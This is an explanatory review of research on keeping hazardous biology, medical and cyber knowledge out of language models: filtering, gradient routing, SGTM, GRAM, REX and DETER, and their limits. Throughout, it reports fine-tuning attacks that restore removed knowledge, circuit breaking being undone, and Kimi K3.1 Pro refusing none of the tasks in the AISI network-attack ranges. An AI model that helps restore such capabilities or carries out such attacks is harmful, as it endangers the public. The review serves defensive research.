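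The researchers tried two ways of filtering a token. Suppose "inserted the catheter" is labelled medical in the sentence "She inserted the catheter before lunch". Loss masking keeps the phrase as context for "before lunch" but doesn't train the model to predict it. The sentence stays coherent, but the model may learn something about catheters from reading it. Removal masks the loss too, and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the words but the text has gaps.

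Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they compared filters that did equal damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology. Filtering of both kinds also became more effective as the models grew. They express this as a "compute slowdown", calculated as follows:

1. Train a model on filtered data with an amount of computing *C*<sub>f</sub>, and measure its loss on medical text.
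2. Train a series of unfiltered models of different sizes, and plot their medical loss against computing. On logarithmic axes the points fall roughly on a straight line.
3. Read off *C*<sub>b</sub>, the computing at which an unfiltered model would have the same medical loss as the filtered one.
4. The slowdown is *C*<sub>f</sub>/*C*<sub>b</sub>.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. A slowdown of 7,000 means the developer used 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same medical ability. Computing rises roughly with the square of model size when developers train each size for the optimal time. A slowdown of 30 therefore gives a 1.8-billion-parameter model the medical ability of an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 gives it that of one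 with about 22 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the measured points. Even if it is off by a good deal, the slowdown from token removal would still be larger than that from document filtering.

When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes, and the one trained with removal described cell division. Both kinds of filtering also lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Performance in other subjects suffered little, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

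The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning from the filtered corpus, where medical text is scarce. An attacker can train on medical text directly, so the attacker wouldn't necessarily have to spend 7,000 times as much. Rathi and Radford used this direct training to compare filtering with the unlearning method published alongside WMDP. Restoring the largest model's medical loss to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

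That last number seems to conflict with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents. The two studies differ in subject, model size, measure of recovery and the safeguard compared with filtering, so neither refutes the other, but the tenfold advantage may not apply to document filters in general. It may also be possible to improve on filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that when medical knowledge was actively suppressed during pretraining, restoring it took more than twenty times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone.

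Filtering also has to start early. In Rathi and Radford's smaller models, waiting until 40 per cent of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, so a developer with a partly trained model can't simply filter the rest of the data. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and train the missing material back into a second version for vetted users, without starting from scratch.

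### Does a model have to know a danger to refuse it?

One objection to filtering is that a filtered model might not notice that a question is dangerous and might respond unpredictably, just as someone who has never heard of nerve agents can't recognise a disguised request for one.

Research on toxic language supports this. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share of the data ranged from zero to 25 per cent. More 4chan data made the models more toxic before any steering, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) could detect more accurately. When the researchers steered the activations away from toxicity, models trained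 on some 4chan data became less toxic than models trained on none, though adding more did not keep increasing the benefit.

They attribute this to a model having more concepts to represent than directions in which to represent them. A rare concept has to share its direction with unrelated ones, so pushing the model away from the rare concept also disturbs the others. With more examples, the concept shares its direction less. They also cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity.

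In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem by rewriting harmful material in a safer context and adding examples of refusals, as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked two of the project's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers.

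O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these results with their own by distinguishing propensities from knowledge. A model can be abusive using words found in any novel, so it can still be abusive after abusive documents are removed, but instructions for a laboratory procedure depend on precise facts from a small number of sources. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Alignment Pretraining*. They found that exposure to discussion of AI misbehaviour can be useful, but still see a role for filtering out targeted technical subjects.

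Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The one trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

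Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder because the words are familiar and the offence lies in their combination. If that is right, a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject *because* it knows nothing about it.

The objection still holds in a narrower form. A filtered model can recognize a removed subject because it is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity does not help it pick out the dangerous part of that subject. In the same study, probes on the token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. A developer who wants a model to discuss one branch of virology and refuse another would need that kind of distinction. The experiment shows that filtering need not weaken refusal, but it used small models and a boundary much clearer than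 the one between vaccine research and weapons research. Filtering might still weaken refusal in the cases that matter most.

### Noisy labels and how a bad filter shows itself

Errors in the labels used to train a filter carry over to the filter. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute, and its output differed from the labels on 11 per cent of tokens.

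Flipping some of the classifier's labels at random tested how much such errors matter. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less harm once the classifier was already bad. Setting a low threshold compensated for some of this. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, the low threshold also made performance somewhat worse in all areas.

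A token classifier trained with one label per document was, surprisingly, only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels also outperformed that model, while document classifiers trained the same way did worse than it.

A classifier can score well and still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tried adding prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their top scorer, as a second check on documents. The resulting filter slightly raised the model's WMDP score instead of lowering it, which they discovered only by training a model on the filtered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Sonnet had done well.

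If the filter has removed too little, the filtered model does as well on the test of hazardous knowledge as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If it has removed too much, scores in neighbouring subjects fall first. A filter that has only removed exam-like text might lower multiple-choice scores but leave the cloze score or the loss on hazardous papers almost unchanged. Unusually quick recovery under fine-tuning would suggest that much of the hazardous knowledge got through the filter.

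Reading a sample of the discarded documents takes less work than any of these tests, but it can't reveal what the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues found that the discards included a news report about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid. Most of the discarded posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also seemed to have been removed by mistake. The researchers did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus because that would have required labelling a great many documents.

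Even perfect labels would identify text *about* a dangerous subject, which may not be the text that teaches the capability. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly which text does teach it. They fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from WMDP's forget set, and calculated how much each token had contributed to its performance on a test of hazardous biology. Retraining without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. The method clearly finds tokens that matter, but it requires working backwards through the entire training run, and they applied it only to fine-tuning, on far less text than a pretraining corpus contains.

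Good labels may run short. Rathi and Radford took theirs from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building its most capable model has no stronger one to do the labelling. Rathi and Radford warn that a model of that size might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

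## Isolating or suppressing knowledge during training

Because filters miss some dangerous documents, several research groups have left such documents in the training data and tried to control what the model learns from them. Most confine this learning to a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. One group instead trains the model to get worse at predicting these documents.

### Gradient routing

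During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, a number showing how a small change in that weight would alter the prediction error. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

Here *w* is the weight, *g* is its gradient and *η* is the learning rate. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a mask *m* that depends on the text. In simplified form, the update becomes:

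*w* ← *w* − *ηmg*

Training on the text updates a weight as usual where *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged where *m* is 0. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction, so the mask only determines which of them are updated based on the error.

To remove a capability, the developer adds extra neurons (small computing units) to some of the model's layers and sets the masks so that training on the forget set mainly changes those neurons. After training, the developer deletes them and trains the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

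Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They then retrained the model on 64 of those stories to see how much of the suppressed knowledge returned. When every story in the forget set was labeled, ordinary filtering resisted this retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, although it made the model worse at the other stories.

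Both methods had the same incomplete labels, so the advantage needs explaining. Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption:

1. The labelled stories teach the extra neurons features that help to predict text about forests.
2. Those features also become active on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the model's errors there.
3. With less error left to correct, the other weights have less reason to learn about forests.

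A separate experiment in a larger model shows the effect more directly. The researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the model's activations, but that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). After brief training on web text to repair the model, and retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The remaining damage was therefore fairly selective, but retraining on two examples is a very weak attack.

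### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues masked gradients during backpropagation, which distorted the gradients of other weights and let some of the dangerous text change shared parts of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They calculate all the gradients normally, then set some to zero just before updating the weights.

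In each layer, the developer reserves a few neurons and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text). These are the forget weights, and the rest are the retain weights. A classifier sorts the training data into three groups:

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled forget | All | Forget weights |
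| Confidently labelled retain | Retain weights | Retain weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

Switching off the forget weights on retain examples trains the model to work without those weights. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets them to zero.

A dangerous document that the classifier misses usually ends up in the unlabelled group, where it can change any weight. Shilov and colleagues tested how much the retain weights learn from such documents by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They put a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, in the unlabelled data. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

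The "leakage" was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or 0.7 per cent. A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100 per cent, because the model would learn from them as normal. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish hidden, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Even without masks, the gradients from Spanish text produced proportionally larger updates in the forget weights than in the retain weights, which also supported the absorption explanation.

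For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. On biology, the SGTM model performed only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1 per cent of the full compute, while the filtered models matched one trained with 4 to 5 per cent.

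SGTM lowered performance on general subjects about as much as a 5 per cent cut in training compute would. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the loss was equivalent to a 38 per cent cut, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. Shilov and colleagues point out that, at any given level of ability in these neighbouring subjects, SGTM leaves the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter does. But a developer who mainly wants to preserve medical knowledge, and can tolerate slightly more knowledge of biology, might still choose the weak filter.

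They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 85 million for the weak filter. It took only 13 million for the baseline, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an unlearning method published alongside WMDP that disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. SGTM therefore took about seven times as many tokens as RMU, but only 8 per cent more than the weak filter.

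The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and recovery after SGTM took two-thirds as many. That is much closer to teaching the subject afresh than to reviving suppressed knowledge. One result, though, suggests that SGTM removed part of the biology only superficially. Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models that they had stopped training early to match SGTM's general ability, and biology at first came back faster after SGTM than after the weak filter. The models were also too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all these results concern text prediction.

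### GRAM and its removable modules

SGTM could in principle give a developer two models from one training run, one with the forget weights and one without. But in the main Wikipedia experiment, even before those weights were deleted, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Looser masking raised this figure to 70 per cent before the deletion but left it at 12 per cent afterwards, so a developer who wants a more useful full model has to accept a less complete removal.

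*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method designed to produce several useful versions of a model at once. Each layer has a large core and one small module for each dangerous subject. The layer adds the core's output to the outputs of the modules that are switched on. Four modules give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, and a company could offer different combinations to different users.

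When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core, and the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues froze them only about half the time. Letting the general weights learn some virology improves the full model, but that knowledge remains after the developer deletes the dual-use module.

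In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared five configurations of this model with five separately trained filtered models. They scored each by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that the ordinary model reached that loss halfway through its training.

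GRAM nearly matched filtering on both the subjects it kept and the ones it removed, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning on the removed subjects about as well as filtering did, whereas the same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues say this models a limited adversary, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

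When the researchers took the labels off half the training data, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Absorption again gave GRAM the advantage, since all the modules were active on unlabelled text and the relevant one tended to do most of the learning. The ratio was still far from zero, partly because the model kept its general language skill, which also helps it predict virology papers.

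The labels were also missing at random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. If it missed every paper on one family of viruses, the virology module might never develop the features needed to absorb the knowledge in those papers. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after fine-tuning. This trend is encouraging, with two caveats. A larger model with its modules deleted is still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than a smaller one. The attack also used half a million tokens at every size. At roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, that was 0.05 per cent of pretraining for the smallest model and 0.0005 per cent for the largest, so the attack was relatively weaker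 on the larger models, where the defence seemed stronger.

Roland and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to GRAM. They trained a model on filtered data, then taught it each dangerous subject through a separate low-rank adapter. This matched GRAM in most tests. GRAM was better when some labels were missing and when several subjects were switched on together, since combining adapters made the model worse at everything.

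Nobody has yet tested how GRAM interacts with post-training, which might spread knowledge from the modules into the core or vice versa. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, is "not sure it ever will be".

### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. REX, the method Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, starts with a model that is already trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight per token.

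1. The developer counts how often each expert is active on hazardous text and on ordinary text. In every layer, the eight with the largest difference are copied to make new experts, and the originals are scaled down to weaken them.
2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones. Ordinary text runs without the new experts and changes only the original ones. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
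3. The developer deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the other weights.
4. The developer puts the new experts back, carries out ordinary post-training, and deletes them again before release.

The biology results for Qwen3.5 show how much each step contributes:

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| After deleting the new experts | 62.9% |
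| After the RMU clean-up as well | 32.4% |
| After post-training with the experts attached, then deleting them | 42.8% |
| After post-training without the experts | 63.0% |

Deleting the experts accounts for 20.3 points of the initial 50.8-point fall, and the RMU clean-up for the other 30.5. When Jin and colleagues applied the same clean-up to the original model, without moving any knowledge first, the score fell to 41.6 per cent. At this stage, moving the knowledge first had lowered the score by about nine points more than conventional unlearning did.

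The paper's main claim concerns later fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of it, the REX model's score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, while the best baseline, a separately tuned version of RMU, rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. But this fine-tuning was the developer's own post-training, done with the new experts attached so they could absorb biology-related updates. The developer then removed them. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts and can't fine-tune it that way.

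The last row of the table is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded the model. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model after deleting the experts, its score rose to 63.0 per cent, regaining 30.6 of the 50.8 points it had lost (60 per cent). They used general instruction data with the life-science subsets removed, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights, where REX had suppressed it without removing it.

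That is still better than the same clean-up without REX, after which the score returned to 78.8 per cent. The comparison can help a company decide how to prepare a model for release, but it does not show how quickly an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the released model on hazardous papers. For open weights, that is the most important test.

The results also vary by model and subject. On another model, Intern-S2, the biology score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent even under the developer's own post-training. On Qwen3.5, the cybersecurity score barely changed, from 28.2 to 27.3 per cent. The full procedure also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects. Before post-training, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on the biology and health parts of MMLU with the full procedure, compared with 85.8 per cent with the clean-up alone.

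### Training against the dangerous documents

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi tested on medical knowledge, has no removable part. They filter out the most medical documents, up to 20 per cent of the corpus, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on a batch from the most medical 5 per cent. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual update, so the weights move in the direction that makes the prediction worse:

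*w* ← *w* + *cηg*

The constant *c* sets the suppression strength, and was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the compute. Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its general abilities, but here the ordinary training steps in between keep repairing the damage.

The two kinds of step need separate optimiser states, which are the running averages of past gradients that smooth each update. When Glarou and Jaggi used one state for both, the suppression looked much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the state also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

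To measure the recovery cost, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. For every model, they searched for the learning rate that got there fastest. The table gives the number of tokens required, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
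|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grows from 3 times at the smallest model size to 20 times at the largest. Even so, the attack on the largest DETER model used only 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens, or 0.01 per cent of the 20.6 billion tokens used in pretraining (20 per parameter). At 40,960 tokens per step, the attack took about 51 steps. It took two or three after filtering alone, so the ratio of 20 is sensitive to small differences in how quickly the filtered model recovers.

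The filtered model recovered so quickly partly because its PubMed loss before fine-tuning was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token was about 19 per cent lower. The DETER model's loss was 8.04 higher than the unfiltered model's, so that probability was about 3,000 times lower. Both models had pretrained on educational web pages, so a few steps on PubMed could also have taught them the style of a medical paper.

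Matching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed did not mean that a model had regained its medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi checked this by measuring the loss on correct answers to medical questions, in models of up to 521 million parameters. At the largest size, fine-tuning the filtered model until its PubMed loss caught up did not make it any better at medical questions. Its answer loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards. The DETER model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, but was still larger than the filtered model's.

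### Comparing DETER with *Deep Ignorance*

The token counts for DETER and *Deep Ignorance* can't be compared to show which defence is stronger, because they measure different things. DETER's 2.09 million is the number of tokens needed to reach a target. The 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* is the size of an attack that O'Brien and colleagues fixed in advance. They ran the full attack against their filtered models, then measured how much hazardous biology knowledge had come back.

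The two studies also tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether theirs could answer questions on hazardous biology. This difference could matter a lot. Both studies tested document filtering, which failed after 0.10 million tokens by the PubMed measure but was still largely effective after 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, about 3,000 times as many. Better filtering is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially as Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99 per cent of the medical documents in their labelled test set.

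The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also nearly seven times the size of the largest DETER model, and the attack on them used about 0.055 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08 per cent, or 16 million tokens for the larger one, which is longer relative to pretraining but much shorter in absolute terms. After this attack, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, but no worse than the models with token filtering.

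A fair comparison would run the same attack on filtered and DETER models of the same size, and report both loss and question-answering accuracy as the number of tokens grows. It would also need to test a hazardous subject, since Glarou and Jaggi have so far tested only medicine. Until then, the 20-fold advantage is evidence that DETER slows the relearning of medical text in small models, but it can't be multiplied by the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering.

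## Where removing data falls short

Filtering, gradient routing and DETER all depend on a dangerous capability coming mainly from dangerous documents. A model may instead develop the capability from general skill, or get what it needs from a document that a user supplies. And if the missing data is free to download, anyone with the weights can restore the capability by training the model on that data.

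### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried removing data when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model released in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company took cyber-related data out of the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. It kept general coding material.

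"Training corpus" probably doesn't mean all the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which suggests that the company did not repeat pretraining. Maier's commentary on the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), places the removal in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a late stage that uses more specialised data. If so, the weights still contained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from its original corpus. Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training, and Moonshot seems to have begun later than that.

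Moonshot used its own unpublished test to measure the effect of removing the data. According to Maier, an agent had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working exploits, with three attempts at each. A version of the model trained without the data removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0 per cent.

Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with probability *p* of succeeding on one attempt would succeed within three with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. The two scores would correspond to values of *p* of 0.54 and 0.42, a fall of about a fifth. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these estimates are rough.

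Even so, the released model beat Kimi K3 on the same test, so the new training added more exploit skill than the data removal took away. The margin may be large, since NIST found in a separate evaluation that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 trials, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

According to Maier, Moonshot traced the growing skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Most of the skill remained after the company removed both. General coding ability is a plausible reason. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it behaves, run it and revise the guess. Programmers fix ordinary bugs the same way. Running the code shows immediately whether a guess was right, so the agent can learn by trial and error what was missing from its training data.

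K3.1 Pro had a lot of practice at this kind of work, which may explain the surviving skill. In one harmless example from Moonshot AI, it spent 167 rounds diagnosing why a simulated human kept falling over, and eventually got it to walk for 11.2 seconds. But the skill could also come from Kimi K3's pretraining, or from security material that the filter missed, such as bug fixes in ordinary code. Telling these explanations apart would require training the model from scratch on filtered data.

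In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the first range in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos came close but never finished. Neither completed Zero Energy, the hardest range.

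Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models ran in the same agent setup, with Mythos's safeguards switched off. The machines on the first range had real-time antivirus, but no human defended any of the networks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company. Ten attempts are also very few, so a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

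The result can't show whether the data removal failed, because AISI did not test a version of Kimi trained with the cyber data. Such a version might have completed six of the ten attempts or the same three. Mythos can't serve as the comparison, because another company built it with different data and methods. Even with the right comparison, ten attempts would have been far too few. To have a good chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent, AISI would need about 350 attempts with each version. Moonshot's own figures are the only direct evidence of what the removal achieved, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

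Kimi also refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Data removal aims to make a model less able rather than less willing, so it would not be expected to produce refusals. But without refusals, an attacker could use Kimi's remaining skill without first having to recover it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that advance the overall frontier of cyber capability. The AISI results fit that aim, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed Zero Energy. However, the standard loosens every time a closed model improves. A developer could meet it indefinitely while releasing ever more dangerous models, as long as another developer had reached the same level of capability first.

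### Documents supplied at run time

A model without dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone pastes in the relevant paper. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers then tested their models on the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

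The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights, but the models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. When the researchers added circuit breaking, the models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

This tests reading comprehension. By design, even a non-expert could find the answer in the abstract, so a good score doesn't show that a filtered model could combine several papers into a plan or work out why an experiment had failed. However, the models were small and saw one abstract at a time. The papers in the forget set average about 6,200 tokens, so a million-token context window, like that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, could hold around 160 of them in full.

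The result matters most for models with search tools, which can fetch the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little to the danger, because a person could use the same search engine without it. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers, discards the irrelevant ones and explains the rest to a novice who could not easily do that work alone.

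A company that hosts a filtered model can screen the documents that reach it. The company can also make use of the model's ability to draw on supplied documents by connecting only trusted users to a database of dual-use research, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Neither option exists for open weights, because the user decides what the model reads. Circuit breaking would remain in the released weights, but even fine-tuning on harmless data undoes it, so it protects mainly against people who don't fine-tune.

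### Protein and DNA models

Some biological models work on sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. The patterns it learns help researchers predict what a mutation will do or design a new protein. Such models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

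Developers of biological sequence models usually release the weights, and refusal training is of little use in a model that takes in sequences rather than requests, so the usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the October 2026 study cited earlier for its criticism of Evo 2, summarises the two best-known cases. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version. They found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

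Neither case showed how hard the exclusion would be to reverse. Other researchers had improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers trained their own comparison models using the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

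They compared an unfiltered corpus with four levels of filtering:

- The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 per cent of the entries.
- A wider one removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- The next removed all viral proteins.
- The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8 per cent.

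They trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the unfiltered corpus and the two most heavily filtered ones.

Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly harmed performance on viral proteins, and the harm was greater in larger models. One test measured the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. The gain on non-viral proteins was almost identical either way.

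The damage was uneven across viruses, though. In the largest model, most of it was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models had also been best at predicting retrovirus sequences. Filtering can only remove abilities the model would have gained from the data, so it achieves little where the unfiltered model is already poor.

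To measure recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. The table gives the computing this took, in exaFLOPs (10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), for models trained with the widest filter. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. For the four smaller models, the first column covers mainly viruses that infect bacteria.

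| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

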